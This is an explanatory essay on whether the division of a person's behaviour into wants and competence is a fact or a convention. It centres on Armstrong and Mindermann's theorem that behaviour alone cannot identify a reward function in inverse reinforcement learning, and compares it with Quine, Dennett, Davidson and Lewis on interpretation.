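# Is the split between what people want and how well they pursue it a fact or a modelling convention?

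## How one pattern of behaviour can be split in many ways

Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers often try to infer what people want from what they do. To do this, they also have to assume something about how well people pursue what they want. For example, a woman on a diet may keep eating cake. On one account, she wants to be healthy but often gives in through weakness of will. On another, she wants the cake, and the diet is mostly something she talks about. Both accounts fit everything she has eaten so far, and with enough care over the details, both can be made to fit everything she will ever eat. They differ over which part of her behaviour to attribute to her wants and which to how well she pursues them. Researchers disagree about whether there is a fact about how to make this division, or whether some ways of making it are just more convenient than others.

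Many purposes don't require separating what people want from how well they pursue it. A baker deciding how much cake to stock needs only a forecast. The separation matters when someone wants to help the woman, or to judge whether a change has left her better off. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from choices, makes the same distinction between methods. A model that recovers preferences assumes that people choose rationally, which a model that only summarises or imitates behaviour doesn't need to do. With that assumption, it can estimate who would gain from a measure no government has tried. The survey's example is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom varied it. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car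 buyers want, and calculated that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would improve the welfare of most citizens. Calling this an improvement in welfare assumes that Danes who bought cars were, by and large, getting what they wanted.

### Policy, planner and reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) makes the division precise by describing a person with three mathematical objects.

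A *policy*, written π, describes what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. A situation can include the whole history that led to it, so the woman's policy can record that she refuses cake on the day after a visit to the doctor. A *reward function*, written R, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1 by how much the person wants it. A *planner*, written p, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes everything about how she reasons and acts, such as her foresight, her forgetfulness and her false beliefs about calories. Given a different reward function, the same planner returns what she would do if she wanted something else but were otherwise the same person.

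A planner and a reward function together make a *planner-reward pair*, or a *split*. The pair is *compatible* with a policy when the planner, applied to the reward function, yields exactly that policy:

p(R) = π

"Wants cake, competent" and "wants health, weak-willed" can both be developed into compatible pairs for the woman on the diet. People who know her would presumably accept one of them, or some subtler mixture, as a reasonable account of her wants and mistakes. That account is the *intended pair*, but the equation does not distinguish it from any other compatible pair.

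Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's policy perfectly. Nobody has such knowledge of anyone, but the assumption isolates the problem, because any remaining ignorance cannot come from too little observation. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, Armstrong assumes that the observer also knows the person's brain wiring. He treats this as another way to learn the policy, after which further observation adds nothing. That step is open to question, because two different mechanisms can produce the same policy, so someone who knows the wiring knows more than the policy.

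### Any reward function fits any behaviour

By Theorem 1 of the paper, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. By the same theorem, for every policy that a planner p can produce, there is a reward function from which p produces it.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so that it returns π for R. The second half restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that could not have produced that behaviour. The woman may want to eat cake, to be healthy, or to ruin the local baker. If she wants to ruin the baker, she pursues that goal very badly, and there is a planner that describes exactly how she fails.

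Refusing to count a function that ignores its input as a planner does not help much. A planner could pursue every goal with perfect competence except the ruin of bakers, and respond to that one goal by going to the party and eating cake. Its output depends on the goal it is given, yet it still produces the observed policy from the strange reward function. Excluding it requires a further claim about how people reason, that their competence has no such odd gaps.

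The mathematics is simple, and the authors call the proof trivial. In the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2018, one reviewer saw little novelty in its impossibility theorem about unknown planners, which was close to one that Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward. The reviewer advised the authors to emphasise simplicity instead.

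Some compatible pairs can be written down mechanically from the policy, without any insight into the person. In each, one half contains all the information about the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of these *degenerate pairs*. Suppose the woman's policy is to walk past the cake at the bakery in the morning, eat it at a friend's party, and eat it at home late in the evening.

In the pair (p_π, 0), an indifferent planner with zero reward, the planner accounts for all of her behaviour. The reward function scores every action at 0, so she wants nothing. The planner returns π whatever reward function it is given, so she still eats cake at night.

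The pair (p_g, R_π) combines a greedy planner with a reward for following the policy, so the reward accounts for all of her behaviour. In each situation s, the greedy planner takes the action a with the highest immediate reward, so p_g(R)(s) = argmax_a R(s, a). The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action the policy prescribes and 0 to any other. On this account, she wants to refuse cake in the morning and wants to eat it at night, each for its own sake, and she never makes a mistake.

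The double negative, (−p_g, −R_π), reverses both halves of the greedy pair. The negative of a planner is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so the anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest score. The reward function −R_π gives −1 to everything she does and 0 to everything else. On this reading, she always does what she least wants to do. The two minus signs cancel, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

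The same method works on any compatible pair of goal and planner, including the intended one. If a goal of health and a weak-willed planner produce her policy, then so do a goal of illness and the same planner reversed, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goal it is given.

Most readers will feel that they could easily discard these pairs. A commenter under Armstrong's post had picked up a kitchen knife that morning, made a sandwich and stabbed no one, and took this as reason enough to reject a reward function that ranked stabbing someone higher. Armstrong agreed that particular pairs are easy to discard. Assuming that people are neither always rational nor always anti-rational removes several at once. But he replied that an enormous number of others remain, and that someone who kept adding information until only the intended reward function was left would in effect have written that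 function by hand. The commenter thought a modest set of tests would already make the harmful candidates rare, and the two did not settle the disagreement. They did agree that the tests are assumptions, which is the point that matters for Theorem 1. For example, "people who make sandwiches usually want sandwiches" is an assumption about planners.

### A count with three situations and two actions

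In a small enough world one can count exactly how much the woman's behaviour reveals. Let there be only the three situations, bakery, party and home, and only two actions, eating the cake and leaving it. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies. Allow eight reward functions, one for each way of giving +1 to one action and −1 to the other in each situation. (The zero reward is missing from this list. Adding it would change the totals and nothing else.)

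A planner is then a table with eight rows, one for each reward function, and each row holds one of the eight policies. There are 8^8 = 16,777,216 such tables. Each can be paired with any of the eight reward functions, so there are 8^9 = 134,217,728 planner-reward pairs.

Now someone observes the woman completely and finds that her policy is leave, eat, eat. A planner and a reward function are compatible with this policy if the planner's table has leave-eat-eat in the row for that reward function. The other seven rows can hold any policy, so each reward function has 8^7 = 2,097,152 compatible planners. With eight reward functions, there are 8 × 8^7 = 8^8 compatible pairs.

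| | Before observing | After observing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs still possible | 134,217,728 | 16,777,216 |
| Pairs for each reward function | 16,777,216 | 2,097,152 |
| Probability of each reward function | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The observation has ruled out seven of every eight pairs, but it has ruled out the same number for each reward function. An observer who began with equal probabilities on all pairs therefore still gives each reward function a probability of one in eight. Starting with a hunch about her wants doesn't help either. If the observer had thought beforehand that a love of cake was three times as likely as any alternative, and had given all planners equal weight, the observation would not change those odds.

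The observer does learn something about the planner. Under equal weights, a complete record of behaviour oddly shifts belief towards planners for which wants make little difference. In 7^8 = 5,764,801 of the tables, about a third, leave-eat-eat appears in no row, so the observer can rule these out. Every other planner's probability becomes proportional to the number of rows in which the policy appears. The indifferent planner has it in all eight rows and becomes eight times as probable as it was.

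All of this depends on the equal weights. Armstrong and Mindermann put the dependence in a formula. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

a sum over planners, and it has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any evidence. Supply a different P(p), and the reward function becomes learnable. Put half of the probability on the greedy planner, for instance, and spread the other half evenly over all the tables. The reward function that favours leave-eat-eat then rises from 1/8 to 9/16. But put that same half on the anti-greedy planner, and the identical observation lifts the exactly opposite reward function to 9/16. Both observers gave the woman's actual policy a probability of one in eight beforehand, so her behaviour cannot count in favour of either of them.

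The post *reward learning summary* says that an observer can learn nothing about the reward without assumptions about the planner, or about the planner without assumptions about the reward. A commenter there proposed resolving this with a prior that favours planners that would earn a high average reward across many randomly chosen reward functions, since evolution should have produced such planners. This prior would rank the greedy planner above the anti-greedy one, as most people do, but it is still an assumption that the observer adds to the record of the woman's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption about wants or rationality a *normative assumption* when observation alone cannot supply it. A prior drawn from evolution is a less clear example than "people who make sandwiches want sandwiches".

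### How this differs from the older ambiguities

Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the task in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they listed degeneracy among its key issues. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, repeat the warning that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. So researchers in the field never assumed that behaviour uniquely determines what someone wants, although the ambiguities they had in mind were milder.

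Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted these ambiguities into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity is a matter of units. If four states have rewards (1, 2, 3, 4), subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). An agent with the new rewards behaves just as before in every environment, just as a shopper's choices don't depend on whether prices are in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh also include here the constant reward function, which can never be ruled out because it makes every action equally good. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the environment is too poor to tell two reward functions apart. If the bakery lies on the woman's shortest way to work, her walking past it every day shows nothing about whether she wants cake. Moving the bakery and watching her again could show more. Amin and Singh prove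 that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of them to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows, up to the choice of units and with the constant reward set aside.

Their proof assumes an agent that behaves optimally in every environment, so the observer already knows how R turns into action and can use each new environment to narrow down R. Without that knowledge, the remedy fails, because a policy in Theorem 1 already covers every situation and the observer in the counting example has no further experiment to run. The remaining ambiguity is also more serious, since rescaling a reward function preserves the order of the person's preferences, whereas replacing R with −R reverses it.

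A milder form of the same trouble sits inside standard practice. People do not make the same choice every time, and a model has to put the variation somewhere. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the two usual treatments. Economists who work on dynamic discrete choice, their term for models of people choosing repeatedly among a few options, suppose that each option receives a random, hidden shock to its value at each moment, and that the person then takes the best. The common approach in machine learning supposes that the person chooses at random, with a bonus for spreading choices out. With the size and average of the shocks suitably fixed, both lead to the same rule,

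π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in situation s and b runs over all the available actions. Kang concludes that no record of situations and choices can tell the two apart. For estimation this hardly matters, since the steady part of the reward is the same in both. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the woman's slice at the party was a mistake. On the economists' telling a passing craving made the cake worth more to her at that moment, and she chose correctly. The machine-learning version has no craving in it, and the slice comes out of the randomness in how she chooses.

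Even with this rule fixed, the behaviour does not fully determine the reward, because adding the same amount to Q for every action in a situation does not change the probabilities. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish this kind of ambiguity, which remains once a model of behaviour is chosen, from the possibility that the model is wrong. They think some error in the model is unavoidable in practice, because a complete account of how wants turn into behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Theorem 1 covers the more extreme case in which the observer tries to learn both the model and the wants from a single stream of data.

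Assuming that people are competent is often sensible. Drivers, for example, mostly know how to get where they are going. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps, and used it to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But if thousands of drivers miss the same badly signed turn, a model that treats them as nearly rational will attribute to them a preference for the longer road, and more trips of the same kind will only strengthen that estimate.

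### Simplicity as a way to choose

Scientists in every field face rival hypotheses that fit the same data, and they commonly prefer the simpler one. The standard formal version of this preference uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a given programming language. Suppose the woman keeps a diary for a thousand evenings and writes "cake" or "no cake" for each. If she ate cake every time, a one-line program that prints "cake" a thousand times reproduces the diary, so its complexity is tiny. If she decided by tossing a coin each evening, almost certainly no program that reproduces the diary is much shorter than one that lists all thousand outcomes.

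A *simplicity prior* gives shorter descriptions a higher probability before any evidence comes in. In the usual version, each additional bit halves the probability, so a hypothesis that is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. For the cake-eater, this means looking for the shortest program that specifies a planner and a reward function that together yield her policy. Planners no longer have equal weights, so the count with three situations does not apply. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplicity prior still fails because degenerate pairs are about as short as any compatible pair can be, a claim that critics dispute.

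The length of a program depends on the language. For any two languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes pages to write. An appeal to simplicity therefore has to mean simplicity in a *reasonable* language, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

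### What it would take for the split to be a fact

People tend to confuse three questions about the cake-eater: whether the split between her wants and her failings is a fact, whether data can select it, and whether the answer matters. Answering one does not settle the others. The number of loaves Parisian bakers made on some morning in 1650 was either odd or even, though nobody will ever find out which. Philosophers speak of *underdetermination* when the evidence so far fits several theories, one of which may still be true, and of *indeterminacy* when no fact makes one of the competing descriptions the true one. Theorem 1 establishes that behaviour underdetermines the reward function. Showing that the reward function is indeterminate takes a further premise, for instance that a person's wants consist only of what shows in the policy. A convention can still matter a great deal, as the age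 of majority does when courts decide cases by it.

Calling the split a natural fact can also mean different things. It can mean that all of a person's behaviour fixes the split, so that only one pair is compatible with the policy. Theorem 1 rules this out unless there are independent grounds for restricting the planners. Or it can mean that the intended pair is the simplest description of the behaviour. That is a claim about the lengths of programs no one has written, and which program is shortest can depend on the language used.

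Or they may mean that the split is present in the mechanism, with one part of the person holding the wants and another making the plans. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money, or she may want Bob's affection and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and the call fits both. Now suppose Alice runs on a readable program. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the code will say that Alice wants money in the first version and Bob's affection in the second. They add that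 this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and neurons have no such names.

In another of Armstrong's examples, even the full program doesn't settle what the machine wants. A simple machine presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. It may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch makes it act against its wishes. It may want the second pressed, in which case the switch lets it act on them. Or the switch may change what it wants. Everyone can see all of the machine's workings, but nothing in them supports one reading over the others. A reader can pick out Alice's aim because her program contains a quantity that it estimates and acts on, but the button-presser has no such part. A commenter under the post concluded that where nobody built an agent out of a planner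 and a reward function, no split of it is true, though some are useful. That may not hold for brains, which nobody built to a specification but which might contain parts that work as Alice's estimate does.

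## The view that the split is a stance we choose

Armstrong extends the commenter's conclusion to people. In his view, an observer chooses to treat someone as a planner with a reward function, and the resulting split is "not a natural fact about the world". He likens this to the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer takes this stance when she ignores the circuits and predicts the machine's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

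The chess player takes the stance to make prediction easier, whereas Armstrong takes it to find out what people want, so that someone can give it to them. Once the observer knows a person's whole policy, every compatible pair gives the same forecasts, so a forecaster has no reason to prefer any of them. But a friend who wants to help the woman on the diet still has to choose between keeping cake out of the house and bringing some. Armstrong therefore regards the split as a separate step after learning the policy, one that more observation does not complete.

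Armstrong tests the difference by imagining unlimited data and unlimited powers of reasoning. Physicists, who are trying to predict what happens in the world and what would happen in circumstances that never arise, could then finish their work. An observer of the woman would know what she would do in every situation, but would still have to decide which pair to act on. He adds that much the same holds when the observer knows only part of the policy, though the treatment gets more complicated.

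The result of the test depends on how one describes the two tasks. Armstrong's physicists only have to predict the world. The woman's observer can also predict her fully, but must then divide her policy into what she wants and how well she pursues it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a critique of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, replies that physicists also need a split, into laws and a starting state, to answer what-if questions. So the test shows that splitting a policy is a different task from learning it, but that task may still have a right answer. For example, an accountant who has a record of all of a firm's transactions may still have to work out which payments were bribes, and her decision doesn't change which ones were.

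### Useful for what?

The commenter who thought that splits are only more or less useful saw a problem with ranking them that way, since it requires assumptions about how to measure usefulness. In the exchange under Armstrong's post, the commenter was content with something rough that might work, and thought Armstrong was looking for something true. Armstrong's position in later remarks about the stance is closer to the commenter's than this contrast implies.

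Usefulness is easy to measure when the goal is prediction. A baker who assumes that the woman wants cake and is competent can check whether the assumption leads to selling her cake at the right times, and drop it if it doesn't. Usefulness is much harder to measure when the goal is to help her, because helping succeeds when she gets what she wants, and the split was supposed to establish what that is. A friend who acts on the wrong pair of preferences and competence will have succeeded by the standard of that pair. So we can't rank the pairs by how useful they are for satisfying her preferences unless we already have some standard for what her preferences are.

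One reader of the post proposed a biological standard for deciding whether the button-pressing machine's switch overrides its wishes, frees it to act on them, or changes them. If pressing the switch lowered the machine's evolutionary fitness, the reader suggested, the switch had probably damaged it, which favours the view that it overrides the machine's wishes. This standard uses a fact from outside the program. But Armstrong and Mindermann reject the general idea of inferring human goals from evolution's, because they are certain that the two are not even roughly the same. People who use contraception are an obvious example.

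The commenter argued that people have no true split because nobody built them out of a planner and a reward function. This makes the answer depend on history, which seems wrong. Two chess programs could be identical line for line, each with one part that scores positions and another that searches for moves, even though a programmer wrote one and a very lucky random process produced the other. If the scoring part shows what the first program is aiming at, it should show the same for the second. An agent's history is at most a clue to whether it has such parts.

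### People judge the same behaviour differently

If people choose the split, we would expect them to choose differently sometimes. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that they do, starting with a comparison between cultures.

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how people in Chicago and in Mysore, in southern India, explain what others do. The Americans were Protestants and the Indians Hindus, according to the Goethe-Institut. Miller asked children and adults why other people had acted badly. Of the explanations that cited either the person or the situation, she measured the share that cited the person, as Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions* describes. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Social Cognitions*, the 8- and 11-year-olds in the two countries did not differ, but the 15-year-olds and adults did. Americans more often cited the person's character.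 A typical answer in Macmillan's textbook section *12.3 Culture* is "That's just the type of person she is". Indians more often cited circumstances, as in "The man is unemployed."

The pattern by age suggests that people learn a way of explaining other people's behaviour as they grow up. Miller attributed the difference to contrasting cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in what the two groups knew or had experienced. That helps Armstrong's case, because if the Indians had just known more about unemployment, the two groups would have had an ordinary disagreement about facts.

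But people can cite character or circumstances without choosing a reward function or a planner. Suppose the unemployed man has stolen something. An American and an Indian could agree on his whole policy, including what he does with a job and without one. They might also agree on the split and mention different causes of the theft, much as one person blames a fire on the match and another on the dry grass. They disagree about the split only if one of them means that anyone with ordinary wants would have stolen in his place, and the other means that he cares unusually little about other people's property. The answers Miller collected fit either interpretation, so they are weaker evidence than they first appear.

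In *Culture and Cause*, a later set of studies, American and Chinese students differed over the causes of social events but not over the causes of physical events. English-language newspapers also explained crimes more by the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes more by the situation. Armstrong would expect these results if people share a way of reading physical causes but have to learn how to read each other. The results don't settle whether there is a fact in either case. People in many places once wrongly agreed that heavier things fall faster, and radiologists can disagree about whether a patient has a tumour even though there is a fact about it.

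The second body of evidence is about rationality itself, and it comes from the *Allais paradox*, a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. In the usual version someone draws one ticket out of a hundred. The person first chooses between options A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | nothing | $1 million | nothing |
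| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people take A, which guarantees a million, and then take D, which has the larger prize. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. The statistician Leonard Savage held that a rational person ignores outcomes that the options share. By his rule, anyone who takes A over B should also take C over D.

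There are at least two sensible ways to split the policy of someone who takes A and D into a planner and a reward function. The planner may be at fault, because the appeal of certainty leads people to misjudge the first choice. Or the reward function may include something that the table leaves out. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a guaranteed million would be bitter, whereas drawing it under D means losing a gamble that one expected to lose anyway. If people want to avoid that bitterness, A and D can be the right choices for them. An observer who calls the choices irrational has decided that the bitterness doesn't count, or doesn't count enough to justify them.

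Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put the paradox to people in 1974 and found that they disagreed about which behaviour was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann report that some participants changed their minds when the two researchers argued for one of the answers. They also cite other work which found that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a split contains information about whoever made it, including that person's culture, personality and recent conversations. They doubt that the woman's own account of her mistakes could settle the matter, since she would have given a different one if her day had gone differently.

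These findings show that judgements of rationality are unstable, but unstable judgements can still be right or wrong. A student who changes her answer to a probability puzzle after hearing a proof has also contradicted herself because of an argument, and nobody concludes that probability is a matter of choice. Judgements of rationality would be different from hers if people were shown to believe whichever argument they heard last. If most people instead reached the same answer after hearing both sides, in either order, that would suggest that there is a right answer. A few participants moved towards the view that the experimenters defended, which could happen in either case.

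Armstrong and Mindermann also have an argument that doesn't depend on surveys. They describe their theorem as a case of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. They put the reward function on the "ought" side and behaviour on the "is" side. This fits well in one respect, because calling the slice of cake at the party a mistake criticises it, and a list of the woman's movements contains no criticism. But the claim that she *wants* cake seems to be about how she is. Her doctor can accept it while believing that she ought to want something else. If anyone could describe her planner as the way her wants lead to her actions, without words like "mistake" and "bias", Hume's point would give little reason to doubt that the split is a fact.

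### Why the split feels obvious

Almost everyone who watches the woman hesitate over a plate of cake feels that they can see her being tempted, not that they are choosing a stance. Armstrong explains this by *theory of mind*, the human ability to attribute thoughts and wants to others. This ability makes it simple to split behaviour into preferences and rationality, a task that is complex without it. Since people find it hard to turn the ability off, the split will always feel simple to them.

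He connects this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that things people do without effort, such as recognising a face, are often among the hardest to program. Armstrong and Mindermann group judgements of irrationality with social skills. Someone may know at a glance that a friend is fooling herself but be unable to write down a procedure for reaching the same verdict.

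Armstrong called three readings of the button-pressing machine natural, and a reader asked why he had left out others, such as a constant reward or a reward for the total number of presses. Nothing in the program favours his three. But he explained them by comparison with coercive brain surgery, release from annoying social obligations and a change in what gives pleasure, all of which happen to people, or could. Someone who knew nothing of human life would have no reason to start with those three readings.

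Theory of mind also helps to explain why people so often agree about what others want. Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. How widely they share them is less clear. Another reader of Armstrong's post argued that people read each other well only because they mostly deal with people like themselves. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard reviewed ethnographic and experimental reports of cultural variation to ask whether parts of the European-American theory of mind are universal. If some parts are not, the split may not seem obvious in every culture.

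An explanation of why something feels obvious does not show that it is false. People also judge distance without effort, using assumptions about light and shadow that they could not state, and objects really are at various distances. One could argue that theory of mind likewise lasted because it is accurate. But Armstrong could fairly answer that its success is evidence that it gets policies right, and can't be evidence that it picks the right pair of planner and goals among those that fit. Our ancestors benefited from knowing what their neighbours would do, and a theory of mind that treated everyone as pursuing the opposite of their goals, with a planner reversed to match, would have given exactly the same predictions.

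### The same argument about translation

Philosophers had a similar dispute about language half a century earlier. In *Word and Object*, Willard Van Orman Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit the occasion just as well. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the *same* as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same", and could translate it as "belongs to the same animal as". The linguist can always balance an odd choice in one place with another elsewhere, just as the two minus signs cancel in (−p, −R). Quine concluded that two complete manuals of translation could conflict with each other while both fitting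 everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them correct.

Noam Chomsky (1969) replied in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* that any interesting theory goes beyond the evidence for it, so there will always be rivals that fit the same evidence. This is true of physics too, yet physicists don't infer that there are no facts about electrons. In the terms used earlier, Chomsky accepted that the evidence underdetermines translation but denied that translation is indeterminate.

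Quine replied to Chomsky that even if every truth about nature were fixed, including those that nobody will ever observe, the choice between the two translation manuals would still be open. Those truths would settle the choice between physical theories, so Quine concluded that indeterminacy of translation comes on top of the underdetermination that affects all science.

Armstrong's argument is structured like Quine's: fixing everything observable about the woman still leaves a choice between splits. Kokotajlo replies, as Chomsky does, that whatever is wrong with this split is also wrong with one that physicists rely on, but he does not draw Chomsky's conclusion. He is inclined to agree that the split is not a natural fact, though he isn't sure. He thinks the question makes no difference to his objection, which is about whether simplicity can find the intended pair; people who agree that a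 split is conventional can still disagree about whether a given method would find it.

Armstrong also departs from Quine in what he holds fixed, and Quine's version is more careful. Quine thought that rival physical theories might fit every possible observation, so he held fixed all the truths of nature and not just the evidence. Armstrong holds fixed only the woman's policy. To make the stronger claim, he would have to hold fixed every physical fact about her and show that the choice between splits was still open.

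Quine's answer works only if rivals exist and survive once all the physical facts are fixed. Quine never produced two complete translation manuals that conflict over whole sentences, and in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) he allowed that the thesis was too broad for an actual example. Preferences meet the first condition more clearly, since Theorem 1 supplies rival pairs for any policy. But the theorem holds only the policy fixed, so the case for the second condition is weaker than Quine's. Alice's readable poker program seemed to settle whether she wanted money or Bob's affection, while the equally visible workings of the button-pressing machine settled nothing. A general argument about policies cannot show whether the woman is more like Alice or the machine.

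Chomsky's side can also ask what belongs on the list of truths about nature. If the list includes the truths of psychology, "she wants to be healthy" might be one of them, and fixing the list would fix the split. If it includes only truths stated in the language of physics, it doesn't mention bankruptcies either, yet the arrangement of all the particles, including those in the courts and the banks, hardly leaves open whether a given firm is bankrupt. Quine would need a reason to think that meanings are not settled in the same way. His reason was that children learn a language from what other people observably say and do, so nothing hidden from observers could be part of what the words mean. Whatever its merits for language, this argument is much less convincing for wants, because nobody has to learn to be hungry by watching others, and a person's hunger could depend on something that never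 shows in anything she does.

### A stance can still be right or wrong

Dennett, who gave the intentional stance its name, did not think that calling the split a stance meant any split would do. In *True Believers* (1981) he imagined Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement without thinking of people as wanting anything. They watch a stockbroker place an order for shares, and foresee each motion of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. According to Dennett, they miss that he could have placed the same order with quite different motions and sounds, and that the market would have responded in the same way. These Martians have what Armstrong gives his physicists, but on Dennett's view they have still failed to notice something objective about the broker.

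Dennett explained what makes such a thing objective in *Real Patterns* (1991). Suppose a picture made of black and white dots shows five black squares partly hidden by random specks. Someone could send the picture by listing every dot, or by writing "five black squares", saying where they are and listing the specks. If the second message is shorter, Dennett counts the pattern as real, whether or not anyone has spotted it. If the specks are so dense that mentioning the squares saves nothing, there is no pattern. By the same standard, "she wants to be healthy but gives in when she is tired" describes a real pattern if using it makes a record of years of the woman's meals shorter than a full list, even after adding the evenings when it fails.

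This means that whether the stance is justified depends on something outside the observer. Dennett's standard is also less strict than Armstrong and Mindermann's requirement that a compatible pair reproduce the policy exactly, since his patterns may have exceptions. One observer may therefore prefer a crude pattern with many exceptions, and another a more elaborate one with few. Dennett accepted that two such observers could attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person and each predict well enough to profit by it, with no deeper fact to decide between them. His standard excludes readings that don't shorten the description of the behaviour, but it wasn't meant to leave exactly one. It can exclude the degenerate pairs only if their descriptions are longer than the intended pair's.

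Donald Davidson, another philosopher who wrote about interpretation, was not troubled by the remaining choice. Temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and nobody asks which is the true temperature. His *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) makes the same point about value. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 (each number multiplied by 15, minus 32) do so equally well. In both lists, the options come in the same order and the two steps between them are equal. The other differences between the lists are not facts about the person.

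Davidson could say this because he had already restricted the acceptable readings with a *principle of charity*. He argued that an interpreter has to assume that the other person is largely rational and has largely true beliefs by the interpreter's own standards. He thought an interpreter who dropped this assumption would no longer have any reason to describe the other person as believing or wanting anything, so he did not regard it as a kindness or as a hypothesis that might turn out false.

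David Lewis (1974) set out a longer list of constraints in *Radical Interpretation*. He asked how knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system would fix what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One constraint is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that he should believe and desire roughly what he ought to, given the life he has had, with allowance for the errors that such a life would produce. Lewis started from all the physical facts, so two people with the same policy and different brains could in principle receive different interpretations. He also took the constraints to be part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire". He wrote that if someone proved that the constraints allowed two perfect but significantly different interpretations of Karl, this would prove we had not yet found all of them.

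Armstrong and Mindermann would call these constraints normative assumptions. They agree with Lewis that people rely on constraints like these, and that behaviour alone doesn't supply them. But for Lewis, someone who says that the woman wants to ruin the baker and is hopeless at it has misunderstood the word "wants", much as someone who calls a married man a bachelor has misunderstood "bachelor". Armstrong would say instead that this person has made an unusual choice.

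Lewis later saw that good reasons alone do not exclude enough interpretations of what a person wants. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he considered a person who seems to want a long life. On a rival interpretation, the person wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If he was born on a Tuesday, the two desires call for the same behaviour. Lewis added a presumption that people want the more natural of such things. This counts against odd desires, much as the assumption of no odd gaps in competence counts against odd planners.

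### What the acceptable pairs have in common

Davidson's comparison suggests a test of whether the split is a harmless convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interchangeable because they agree on so much, so we can ask what all the acceptable ways of making the split agree on.

If every compatible pair is acceptable, the pairs agree only on the policy. By Theorem 1, any reward function belongs to some compatible pair, so the pairs share no preference, however modest, that we could attribute to the woman. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) rank everything she could do in opposite orders. Converting between them is like converting between a thermometer and an instrument that reads higher as the weather gets colder, when neither is marked to show which is which. The comparison with temperature is therefore not reassuring until some constraint of charity is in place.

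In the small world of three situations, the woman leaves the cake only at the bakery. Suppose that charity requires her to do what she wants in at least two of the three situations. Four of the eight reward functions meet this constraint. One matches her behaviour throughout, and each of the other three departs from it in one situation. The reward function that is the exact opposite of her behaviour is ruled out. The remaining four are not unanimous about any single situation, but in all of them she wants cake at the party, at home or in both places. Every acceptable pair now includes that modest preference.

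If we assume her wants don't change from place to place, she wants either to eat the cake everywhere or to leave it everywhere. Of the four reward functions, only the one that favours eating cake in all three situations fits this assumption. On this account she wants the cake, and her refusal at the bakery is the mistake.

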